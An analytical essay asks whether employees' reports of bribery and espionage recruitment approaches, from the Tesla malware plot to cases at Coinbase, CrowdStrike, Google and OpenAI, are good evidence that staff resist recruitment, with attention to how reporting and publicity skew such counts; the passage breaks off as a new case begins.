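# Reported recruitment approaches as evidence that staff resist bribery and espionage

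## What is a recruitment approach, and why count the reports of them?

A recruitment approach is an attempt by an outsider to get an employee to misuse their access to a building, a computer system or information the employer keeps secret. The outsider may use money, flattery, romance, a fake job offer or threats. Spies recruit people this way, and so do criminals who would rather pay someone for a password than try to crack it. Some of the people they approach refuse, and some report the approach. A contact report is an employee's account, given to their employer or the authorities, of a contact that may be a recruitment approach. Security staff use these reports to learn who is approaching whom. The reports also look like evidence about the workforce, because employees who keep turning down bribes and reporting them may be hard to recruit. How well the reports support that conclusion depends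 on what happens between the approach and the report.

Whether an approach counts depends on what the outsider wants, so it still counts if the employee takes it for small talk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND of how outsiders might steal AI developers' techniques, describes one such method, elicitation, in which the outsider steers a friendly conversation so that the employee gives away something sensitive without noticing. The study also lists several ways of getting secrets through people that fall outside the definition. An adversary can train its own agent and help that agent get hired, or invest in a company and use the investment as leverage over the management. An employee with a grudge can go looking for a buyer. None of these involves an outsider trying to turn a serving employee, so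 even a perfect record of recruitment approaches would miss them.

### Who makes the approaches

Criminals mostly want access, which they can use to steal or extort. An employee who runs a file or lends a password saves them the work of breaking in. In 2020, for example, a Tesla employee was offered $1 million to plant malware. States mostly want secrets. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, an alert on behalf of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes Chinese intelligence officers who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. They look for people with security clearances, but also for academics, journalists and others with only indirect access to government information. Competitors also want secrets, for commercial use.

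Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into tiers by their resources. One tier includes well-known criminal hacking groups and industrial-espionage organisations, which have roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million for an operation. The next tier up includes many foreign intelligence agencies, which have about a hundred people, a year, up to $10 million and the legal cover a state can give. These differences probably affect how attackers approach staff. A gang that has to recover its costs has reason to make its request early, whereas an intelligence service can let a friendship or a romance develop for a long time before anyone asks for anything.

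A single approach can have more than one kind of sponsor. The US trade secrets statute, in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 1839*, defines a "foreign instrumentality" to include any firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A rival company may therefore be acting for a state, and an engineer it approaches is unlikely to know.

### How an approach differs from a job offer

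Competitors also contact each other's staff for lawful reasons, such as offering an engineer a job at twice the salary. An employer that counted every such contact as a recruitment approach would mostly be counting ordinary job offers.

Under US law, whether a rival has acted improperly depends on how it gets its information. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1839* defines "improper means" to include bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to breach a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, independent derivation or other lawful means. Employees may take general know-how to a new employer. A federal appeals court, quoted in The IT Law Wiki's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996*, held that the Act does not punish competition that relies on a competitor's former employees, but targets the exploitation of confidential information by those employees or the firms that hire them. In June 2026,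 a judge applied a similar distinction when she dismissed, for the second time, X.AI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

A useful way to tell a recruitment approach from a job offer is to look at what the outsider asks for. An outsider who says "Come and work for us" is making a job offer, but one who says "Send us the training code before you hand in your notice" is making a recruitment approach, even if a real job comes with it.

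The revealing request may come late. CPNI's *Think before you link*, guidance from the British government's former centre for protecting national infrastructure, warns of hostile actors who pose as recruiters or talent agents with enticing opportunities. The Government of Canada describes a sequence in which the employee answers an advertisement, sometimes has an interview, and writes a trial report on a fairly general topic before anyone asks for privileged information. Until then, the employee has seen only what an honest consultancy might also do, so the test is inconclusive.

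### Why an AI developer's staff matter

An AI developer's most valuable possession may be the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A trained model consists largely of its weights, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of an earlier RAND study co-written by Irregular's chief executive, describes possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

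Encryption, passwords and network barriers keep out people who lack permission, but an employee who takes a bribe already has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore place insiders in the same tier as organised cybercriminals. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but a senior researcher, for example, may already have access that the criminals would need months to gain. The insider also does not have to carry out the whole attack. Attackers chain techniques together, and a recruited employee might only smuggle out a storage device, or open a way into a network that someone else then exploits.

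Weights sit on servers, where a developer can guard them centrally. The techniques behind them are harder to confine, since an engineer can convey a valuable idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code. A developer can limit the damage by compartmentalising, so that fewer people know or can reach everything, but some staff still need enough access to do the work. The experts whom the RAND team consulted repeatedly put human intelligence, which means getting information through people, at the top of their concerns. Their professional judgment is about what attackers could do and doesn't measure how often they try. Part of the worry is also about staff who let things slip at conferences or parties without anyone having to bribe or threaten them.

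Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in a filing before its stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

### Why not stage a bribe?

The direct way to learn whether employees would take a bribe is to have someone offer them one, but Europe's central bankers advise against it. Under their TIBER-EU framework, hired testers stage realistic attacks on a financial firm's live systems. In its guidance on choosing the testers, the European Central Bank, ECB (2025), asks for skill in deceiving people and the ability to mimic a nation-state. Yet in the framework itself, the ECB (2025) tells firms to include in the contract a list of forbidden activities, among them blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. A staged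 threat frightens a real person and may be a crime whatever the motive. A staged bribe tempts someone into a betrayal that a real outsider might never have proposed, and the employer must then decide what to do with an employee who accepted a fake offer. Asking for consent beforehand would reveal the test. TIBER-EU covers financial firms and does not bind AI developers, so it shows where careful testers stop but not what the law allows elsewhere. Reports of real approaches seem to avoid these problems, because a real adversary makes the offer and the employer only has to ask staff to report it and count the reports.

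### Five steps from an approach to a statistic

An approach appears in a count of refusals only if an outsider makes it, the employee recognises it, refuses it and reports it, and somebody records the report. Ruth, an invented engineer, looks after the servers on which an AI developer keeps its weights. If any one of these steps doesn't happen, the count won't include an approach to her.

A recruiter may never approach a given employee. For example, a recruiter might draw up a list of engineers, look at Ruth's profile, and write to a colleague with debts instead. Ruth has faced no temptation, and her employer has no contact report from her. It would also have none if she had taken a bribe and kept quiet.

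Suppose the recruiter does write to her. A small consultancy offers a fee for a few pages on how large companies store their data. Ruth takes this for freelance work and declines because she is busy. She has turned down a recruitment approach without recognising it, so she doesn't think to tell anyone. With a free weekend, she might have written the pages and still not thought to mention it. Official warning signs would be of limited help to her. The Victorian Government, in Australia, tells its employees to be wary of people who show excessive interest in their activities or a fascination with one part of their work, and of being introduced to a second person who shares that fascination. An AI researcher can encounter all of these at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the field's habit of open discussion makes researchers receptive to technical conversation, and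 that they may not know which details their employer considers protected.

The consultancy might then write again, offering ten times the fee for the procedure by which staff get access to the weights. This time Ruth understands that it is trying to recruit her. If she accepts, she has every reason not to report the offer, and silence in this case should worry her employer most. She might also report the offer before refusing it, by ringing the security desk and letting them tell her what to say.

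If Ruth refuses, she may still keep the approach to herself. Perhaps she is embarrassed to have replied to the first letter, or thinks the matter too small to report, so she blocks the sender and goes back to work. *Think before you link*, a campaign by the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA, the successor to CPNI), teaches British staff "4Rs" for suspect online profiles: recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it to the security manager, and remove the contact. Ruth has skipped the third step, so she has kept her employer's secrets safe but left no record of doing so. Some people, such as US security-clearance holders, are formally required to report approaches, but a report still depends on the person recognising what has happened and choosing to comply.

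Someone then has to record the approach. Ruth might mention the letters to her manager over lunch, and he might congratulate her but not write anything down. Or the security desk might log her message as phishing, which is mass-mailed fraud, so that it is counted under another category. The design of the form also affects what gets recorded. James Cook University, another Australian employer, has a *Foreign Contact Concern Report* that asks for the name and citizenship of a foreign national. A member of staff whom a domestic criminal had tried to bribe would struggle to fill it in. The Victorian Government's instruction is broader, with staff asked to file a contact report when contact with anyone seems suspicious, unusual or persistent, or becomes ongoing.

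Such a broad instruction asks staff to report suspicions, which is necessary because an employee who waited for proof would usually report too late. Some of the people they report will turn out to be honest recruiters or curious academics. A count of contact reports can therefore include contacts that were not approaches as well as miss real ones, and the total alone does not show how many of either there were.

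### Resistance and reporting

Resistance means refusing a recruitment approach and continuing to refuse it. Reporting means telling the employer or the authorities about the approach. An employee can do either without the other. If Ruth blocks the sender and tells no one, she has resisted, but the count of reports does not include her. She might instead report the consultancy's letters in good faith, then accept a larger offer six months later when her circumstances have changed. The records would still list her refusal, although in the end she did not resist.

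The words "continuing to refuse" matter because outsiders come back, and some first gain a hold over the person they want to recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary can do this by talking someone into a small favour that seems harmless, then threatening to expose it as a serious offence unless they keep cooperating. If Ruth had written those first few pages, she would later have to keep refusing under that threat as well, and a contact report she filed before the threat came could not show whether she did.

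## What happened when a Tesla employee was offered $1 million to plant malware?

Court papers document one recruitment approach from the first message to the recruiter's sentence. Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, tried to recruit a man who worked at Tesla's battery factory near Reno, Nevada. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn statement by FBI agent Michael Hughes. Hughes named neither the employee nor the company, but Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had confirmed in a tweet that Tesla was the target.

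### A visit from an acquaintance

The two men knew each other from 2016. Kriuchkov got the employee's number from a mutual acquaintance and messaged him on WhatsApp on 16 July 2020. He said he would be travelling in the United States and offered to drive from California to Nevada to see him. The employee invited him to visit. Kriuchkov flew into New York on a tourist visa on 28 July, bought a phone, travelled to San Francisco, and on 31 July drove a rented Toyota to a hotel just outside Reno.

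They spent the weekend sightseeing with two of the employee's associates, first at Emerald Pools in California and then at Lake Tahoe. Kriuchkov paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel. He tried to stay out of the photographs, though he reluctantly posed for one at sunset. Hughes wrote that recruiters often spend lavishly on their targets and that criminals often avoid cameras. A host could easily have taken the spending for good manners and the avoidance of cameras for shyness. Kriuchkov later admitted that he had come to the country to see the employee, so the recruitment approach had begun with the first message. However, he asked for nothing improper for 18 days.

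On the evening of 3 August he took the employee to dinner and then to a bar, where they drank until last call. He placed his phone on top of the employee's and put both at arm's length. Then he said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to put malware on their employers' computer systems. The employee could receive the malware on a USB drive or as an email attachment. The group would flood Tesla's network with junk traffic from outside. While the security staff dealt with that, the malware would extract the company's data. The group would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid.

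Kriuchkov offered the employee $500,000, in cash or bitcoin. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add part of his own fee. He told the employee to think about it for a few days and not to tell anyone.

### Tesla heard before the FBI did

News reports differ on whom the employee told. Pressman wrote that the employee contacted the FBI, and Cimpanu (2021) wrote the same in *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty*. Electrek's *Tesla and FBI prevented $1 million ransomware hack at Gigafactory Nevada* reports that he told Tesla, which told the FBI.

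The official documents match Electrek's version. Hughes wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice complaint that the company had told the FBI about the offer. He added in a footnote that the FBI recruited the employee as a source after the employee reported Kriuchkov to the company's security office. The department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* gives the same order of events and adds that the company contacted the FBI promptly.

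Hughes did not say when the employee reported the offer, but the employee, Tesla and the FBI must all have acted within four days. Kriuchkov made the offer on the evening of 3 August, and FBI agents were watching when he next met the employee, at about 5 p.m. on 7 August. Electrek's claim that the employee told Tesla "immediately" may be right, though he could also have thought it over for a day or two.

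Because the employee went to Tesla's security office first, the company had its own report of the approach. If he had gone straight to the FBI, Tesla would have depended on the agents to tell it, and anyone studying the company's records might have found no report to count.

### How $500,000 became $1 million

Kriuchkov messaged the employee at about three in the morning on 7 August, asking to meet after work. The employee made excuses, but Kriuchkov insisted, saying he had driven 12 hours to meet. They talked in his car at a petrol station while the FBI recorded them with the employee's consent. The employee said the request had caused him a lot of stress and he would need more money if he agreed. Kriuchkov asked how much, and the employee said $1 million. He also wanted $50,000 in advance.

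The employee himself named the $1 million figure, while he was cooperating with the FBI. The offer he had reported to Tesla was $500,000 plus an unspecified share of Kriuchkov's fee. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reports that the judge also put the bribe at $500,000. The $1 million figure is good evidence of what the group would promise for access to Tesla's network, but the employee never had to turn that sum down on his own.

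The negotiations went on for two more weeks, and the FBI recorded most of them. On 17 August Kriuchkov telephoned an associate, who proposed putting the money into an online escrow account, where a third party would hold it until the employee had done the job. Kriuchkov said that the group expected to get $4 million from Tesla and had to pay $250,000 for malware written for Tesla's network. The group now also wanted the employee to help design the attack by describing the network and its authorisation procedures.

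The next day Kriuchkov reported that the group had agreed to $1 million and had cut his own fee to $250,000. The group still refused to pay anything in advance, so he offered to record a video promising the money. On 19 August the group agreed to an advance of between $8,500 and $11,000 in bitcoin. Kriuchkov installed an anonymous web browser on the employee's phone and started to help him set up a bitcoin wallet. On the FBI's instructions, the employee stopped him so that the FBI could create the wallet and have access to it.

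At their last meeting, on 21 August, Kriuchkov said the group was busy with another victim and that the advance would be late. He gave the employee a phone to keep in airplane mode until a smiley face arrived on WhatsApp.

### The arrest and the sentence

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), Kriuchkov drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles after the FBI contacted him, and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country. The FBI arrested him in Los Angeles on 22 August.

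He first pleaded not guilty, but on 18 March 2021 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage a protected computer. The malware never reached Tesla's network, but the offence still carries up to five years in prison. On 24 May Judge Miranda Du sentenced him to ten months, roughly the time he had already spent in custody, with deportation to follow. She also ordered him to pay about $14,825 for the time the company spent investigating the attempt and turning the case over to the FBI, SecurityWeek reported.

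### Strong evidence about one employee

The employee cannot have mistaken this approach for freelance work and turned it down unknowingly, because Kriuchkov told him what the malware would do, who would suffer and how much he would earn. He had up to four days alone to consider an offer of half a million dollars, and he reported it to the security office. Hughes wrote that the employee neither requested nor was offered payment or help with immigration for cooperating, and attributed his cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company.

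His account also has unusually good support. The recordings only began on 7 August, so the employee is the main source for the conversation in the bar, but Kriuchkov went through the scheme again in the recorded meetings and repeated enough of that conversation to leave little doubt about it. The FBI's translations of the WhatsApp messages matched what the employee had told agents, and Kriuchkov eventually pleaded guilty.

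The employee resisted by reporting Kriuchkov's plan instead of carrying it out. He never said no to Kriuchkov. Electrek noted that he "didn't refuse", and once he was working for the FBI, his task was to look willing. The later meetings add little evidence of resistance, because the FBI was recording his conversations and he had no real chance to accept a bribe. Kriuchkov also didn't threaten him or spend months cultivating him, so the case doesn't show how he would have responded to that kind of pressure.

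### Why it is weak evidence about his colleagues

The public knows about the Tesla case because the employee reported it. Suppose the group had made the same offer to two of his colleagues that summer, and one ignored it while the other accepted and was never caught. Nothing in the complaint suggests this happened, but if it had, the public record could look the same.

Kriuchkov claimed that the group had undetected insiders at other companies. He told the employee that someone at each of its earlier targets had installed malware for it, and that the insider from its oldest project, three and a half years before, still worked at the target company. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade a nervous man that he would not be caught, and Hughes did not confirm the claim. Kriuchkov also admitted that one project had failed because of the insider. If even one of his success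 stories was true, an employee somewhere took the money and did not report the approach.

Kriuchkov chose an employee he had met before and could talk to in Russian. A recruiter presumably picks the person he thinks most likely to agree, so this refusal is slightly stronger evidence that staff resist bribery than one from a randomly chosen employee would be. It is still only one refusal, and Tesla had many other employees whom Kriuchkov had no friendly way to reach.

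The publicity also depended on Kriuchkov's arrest. *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla* (Ritter, Bajak and Sonner) reports that experts considered the case exceptional because he risked bribing someone in person instead of hacking from a distance. Travelling to Nevada put him within reach of American police. A recruiter who stays abroad and sends messages is much less likely to end up in court, so the public will probably hear of a refusal only if the employee or the employer publishes it.

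### The BBC reporter who told his editor

In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes an attempt to recruit him. In July 2025 a stranger calling himself Syndicate, or Syn, contacted him on the messaging app Signal, claiming to recruit for Medusa, a criminal operation that lets affiliates use its platform to hack and extort organisations. Syn first offered Tidy 15% of any ransom in return for access to his computer, then raised the offer to 25% and talked of demanding tens of millions. He also promised a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000, which Tidy would keep whatever happened to the ransom.

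Tidy took advice from a senior editor and then played along to see how such deals work. Three days later, after Syn had sent him computer code to run on his work laptop, he decided he needed the BBC's security experts. It was a Sunday, and he planned to speak to them the next day, but the criminals first flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one by mistake or to make them stop. He rang the security team, who cut him off from every BBC system as a precaution. Syn apologised and said the offer still stood, then disappeared when Tidy stopped replying.

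Tidy told his employer about the approach early, but he told a newsroom editor, and the security team learned of it only after it had turned into an attack. A tally kept by that team would have missed the approach for those three days, and perhaps permanently if the criminals had given up.

Tidy was also an unusual target. He reports on cybercrime, so he recognised the offer at once and had a professional reason to tell an editor and write about it. Syn seems to have mistaken him for someone with high-level technical access. A BBC IT worker might have refused the same offer just as firmly, but would have been much less likely to publish an article about it. Like Kriuchkov, Syn boasted of insiders elsewhere, naming a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. He also said Tidy would be surprised how many employees would give the gang access.

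### Coinbase and CrowdStrike

In two other cases from 2025, insiders did help the criminals. The first was at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that criminals offered its customer support agents cash to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and identity documents. They wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase put the likely cost at between $180 million and $400 million.

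In *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, Weiss and Roberts (2025) traced part of the scheme to a service centre in Indore, India, run by the outsourcing company TaskUs. TaskUs said it had identified two people there who illegally accessed a client's information, and it believed the same campaign had recruited workers at other providers. It also laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore, but that is not a count of people who took bribes. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month, and a crypto investigator argued that such wages give agents an economic reason to accept bribes.

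That is plausible, and it suggests that a Tesla employee's refusal is a poor guide to how a company's outsourced workers would behave. But low pay can't be the whole explanation, since nobody has published how many agents on the same wages turned the money down. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in a video transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller that the attackers had approached overseas agents "looking for a weak link", which implies that some of those agents refused.

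Coinbase's own monitoring exposed the insiders. Its *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that the company had detected the improper access and fired those involved before anyone tried to extort it. The $20 million ransom demand arrived on 11 May 2025, and Coinbase announced the breach four days later, several months after it had discovered the theft. It refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. In December, Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported that Armstrong had announced an arrest.

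The second case was at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. It told The Stack that it had fired an insider in October 2025, after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. The public found out the following month, when a hacking group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted the pictures on Telegram (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

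The claim that he sold access comes from the hackers. They said they had offered him $25,000, a twentieth of the original Tesla offer, and that he had given them authentication cookies, small files that can let someone take over a logged-in session. They also said CrowdStrike caught him before they could use the cookies. CrowdStrike said nobody had compromised its systems.

The hackers are not reliable witnesses. According to SecurityWeek, they first presented the pictures as proof that they had broken in through another company's software. It is also unclear who started the conversation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, wrote that the hackers had "agreed to pay" the insider, which would also fit an employee who went looking for a buyer and so had no recruitment approach to resist.

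### Why two refusals and two betrayals don't make a score

| Case | Person approached | Offer | How the employer found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | Factory employee who knew the recruiter | $500,000, later $1 million | The employee told the security office | Prosecutors charged the recruiter |
| BBC, 2025 | Cyber correspondent | 15%, then 25%, of a ransom | Tidy told an editor, then the security team | Tidy wrote an article |
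| Coinbase, disclosed 2025 | Overseas support agents | Cash | The company monitored access to customer data | The company announced it after a ransom demand |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Employee; unclear who made first contact | $25,000, according to the hackers | The company investigated | The hackers posted his pictures |

The employer first learned of both refusals from the employee, but had to discover both betrayals itself. People who take a bribe seldom report it, so almost all the cases that employees report will be refusals, however many of their colleagues accepted. If an AI developer publicised three refusals by its own staff, it would show that three people resisted, but it could not work out from them what share of its workforce would.

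Publicised betrayals are a selected sample too. Reports of them come from companies that caught the insider, or from criminals who wanted a ransom or an audience. CrowdStrike had known about its insider for weeks before the hackers posted his pictures. If the hackers hadn't posted them, the public might never have heard of him.

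## Have staff at AI companies reported approaches?

At least one employee has reported an approach. An engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times that a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York in 2026. She said she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later she suggested lunch near his hotel. He said something "felt off", so he reported her to Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy. The Times published the story on 2 December, and *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, repeats the main details.

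Nearly everything known about the encounter comes from unnamed sources. The engineer spoke on condition of anonymity, and IANS does not identify the second person who confirmed his account. That person might have handled the report at Google or only heard the story from the engineer. IANS also does not explain why the woman was judged to be a spy, and it mentions no arrest or charge. The Tesla case is much better documented.

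The engineer's story is better evidence of alertness than of resistance, because in the published account the woman at the gym never offered him money or asked him for a secret. If she was a spy, he became suspicious unusually early, when she had asked only for lunch and he had little to go on except a convenient coincidence about his home town. The Tesla employee went to security only after Kriuchkov had made his offer.

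A case from outside the AI industry shows the kind of evidence that is missing within it. *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes an email to a staffer on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party. The sender claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy and offered $10,000 for insights into US policy. The staffer told his supervisors. Because his report included the price and the service requested, it shows that he passed up a specific temptation.

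### Have honey traps at Google really doubled?

IANS reported that an unnamed member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain leverage over someone, had nearly doubled over the last year. IANS did not give the number of incidents, so the rise could be from three to almost six or from 50 to almost 100.

Foreign intelligence services may well be sending more people, but staff may also have become quicker to suspect a stranger and readier to mention it. Suppose outsiders approach 100 employees in each of two years, and ten of them tell the security team in the first year. If a training course persuades another ten to speak up in the second year, reports double even though the number of approaches hasn't changed. Reports can even fall while attempts seem to rise, as IANS's figures for US defence contractors in fiscal 2025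 suggest.

The estimate also covers only one method, so it would leave out an employee who refused a bribe from a criminal gang or ignored an approach from a fake consultancy.

A yearly count of reported approaches would be more useful, especially with the size of the workforce and a definition of what the company counted. Neither IANS nor the other press accounts of security at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed below cite such a count from any of the three companies. For now, the closest thing to a public statistic about reported approaches at an AI developer is one unnamed person's estimate. The companies may well keep a count privately, since their security teams have to log reports somewhere.

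### What the companies tell their staff

All three companies issued security advice in 2026, according to the Times article. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes security briefings at OpenAI that use old Russian operations as examples. In one, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried different women, and men, to find out what might tempt each diplomat. The leading AI companies also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe office whiteboards in case someone uses the cleaners to get information.

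Much of this advice is about avoiding contact or hiding information. It may work, but an employee who stays away from strangers at a conference has no approach to refuse or report. The champagne story is more useful for recognising an approach, because staff can learn from it that a recruiter who fails once may send somebody quite different.

The advice might even discourage some reports. An engineer who meets a suspicious woman while drinking alone in a hotel bar can't report her without admitting that he ignored the advice. If his company is already considering whether to send single men abroad, he may also fear that he will lose his next trip by reporting her.

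### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI companies have been hiring their own counterintelligence staff, according to figures Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

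These figures show that the companies take the threat seriously enough to spend money on it. They are poor evidence of how often anyone approaches staff, since a company might hire after a frightening news story or before a stock-market listing. The new investigators may also increase the number of recorded approaches by giving staff someone to tell and by following up reports that nobody had time for before.

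Constantin, summarising a Financial Times article, writes that Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and keeps parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". Monitoring may catch an employee who accepts a bribe, but it could also make honest employees more hesitant to report an embarrassing encounter if the team that takes reports also investigates staff.

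In its securities filing, Anthropic warned investors about pressure on its staff, but only as something that could happen. Companies warn investors about risks whether or not they have happened, so the warning does not show that any Anthropic employee has faced such pressure. Constantin also quotes the filing as saying that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have already targeted the company and that Anthropic expects this to continue, but a false job application is not an attempt to recruit existing staff.

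### Linwei Ding and the outside tip

The best-documented betrayal at an AI developer came to light without a contact report. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had taken more than two thousand pages of secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

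The news magazine The Wire China used messages shown at the trial to reconstruct Ding's contacts with outsiders. In August 2020 Ding began talking on the messaging app WeChat to a recruiter in China called Julian Li. The conversation lapsed until May 2021, when Ding sent his CV. Li then did what looks like ordinary headhunting, putting him in touch with six Chinese companies and passing on their rejections, one of which said he had too little experience with graphics chips.

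In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. Ding also began uploading Google files to a personal account that month, starting with 129 documents on 21 May. In June Yuan offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted.

In August, while Ding still worked at Google, Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's internal network, and suggested that Ding tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that it would be better to wait until he was back. Yuan then asked whether any confidentiality rules applied, and Ding said they covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job.

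Yuan's message comes closest to a recruitment approach if the test is what the outsider asks for, though Yuan may have wanted only a general description. Ding had started copying files three months earlier, so the message cannot explain why he began. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded Google's secrets to Rongshu or anyone else, and in 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company. He seems to have been ambitious and to have wanted to use what he had taken, and he may not have needed much persuading.

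Google nearly failed to catch Ding. In early December 2023, its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files from his work computer to his personal storage. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, asked him on a video call whether he had another job or was looking for one. Ding, who was in China raising money for his company, said no. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted Google's confidential documents and then closed the case, although Ding had by then uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

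Later that month someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing, in which he boasted about what he had built at Google. Google suspended his access about an hour later and referred him to the FBI on 5 January 2024. The Wire China writes that nobody knows who sent the tip.

Google had software to detect this kind of theft. One of its security staff, Matt Linton, testified that Ding had copied and pasted the text in a way that removed the labels the software checked for. Coinbase's monitoring led it to its insiders, but Google's produced a warning that an investigator misread. If the unknown informant had said nothing, Ding might have flown back to Beijing on 7 January as planned, leaving Google with a record of one minor, settled policy breach.

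While Ding was away, an intern swiped his badge at the office at his request. She told the court that he hadn't mentioned his start-up and that colleagues often swiped each other in. She may have had no reason to suspect spying, and she could not have filed a contact report because nobody had approached her.

### The recorder behind the television

The Associated Press reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace its origin. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer from Saudi Arabia, near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a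 camera inside the room. The FBI says this camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. It is not known whether any outsider approached him. Ma writes that the Justice Department alleged he was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, but such contact would not necessarily involve a request to spy. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer wrote in a court filing that they had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. According to IANS, prosecutors are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds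 of audio files on his computer.

The case is therefore not yet evidence of whether staff resist recruitment. If the charge is true and Alfozan acted on his own, he had no approach to refuse. If someone recruited him, OpenAI learned of it from a device in a television, not from a colleague who had turned down the same offer.

### Stalking at Palantir

On 18 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over the alleged surveillance of staff at a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The Justice Department did not name the company, but *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that people believed it was Palantir. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), a Newsweek opinion piece, names Palantir and gives the fullest list of the allegations. The FBI says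 the Russian government recruited, directed and paid D'iu. He allegedly watched employees at their homes, followed one woman for nearly 30 miles, and tried to photograph computer screens in coffee shops.

Durns mentions no offer or threat to any employee, so the published allegations describe surveillance rather than a recruitment approach. It might have been preparation for one. The FBI found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and notes on their strengths and weaknesses, which could help a recruiter choose whom to approach.

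Someone did make a report in this case, but to the police. D'iu allegedly changed his car and telephone number afterwards. An employer that asked staff only about people who had spoken to them would not have heard about a stranger in a car, though seeing one could be the earliest sign of an approach that an employee can notice.

### A chief executive who says he suspected nothing

US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

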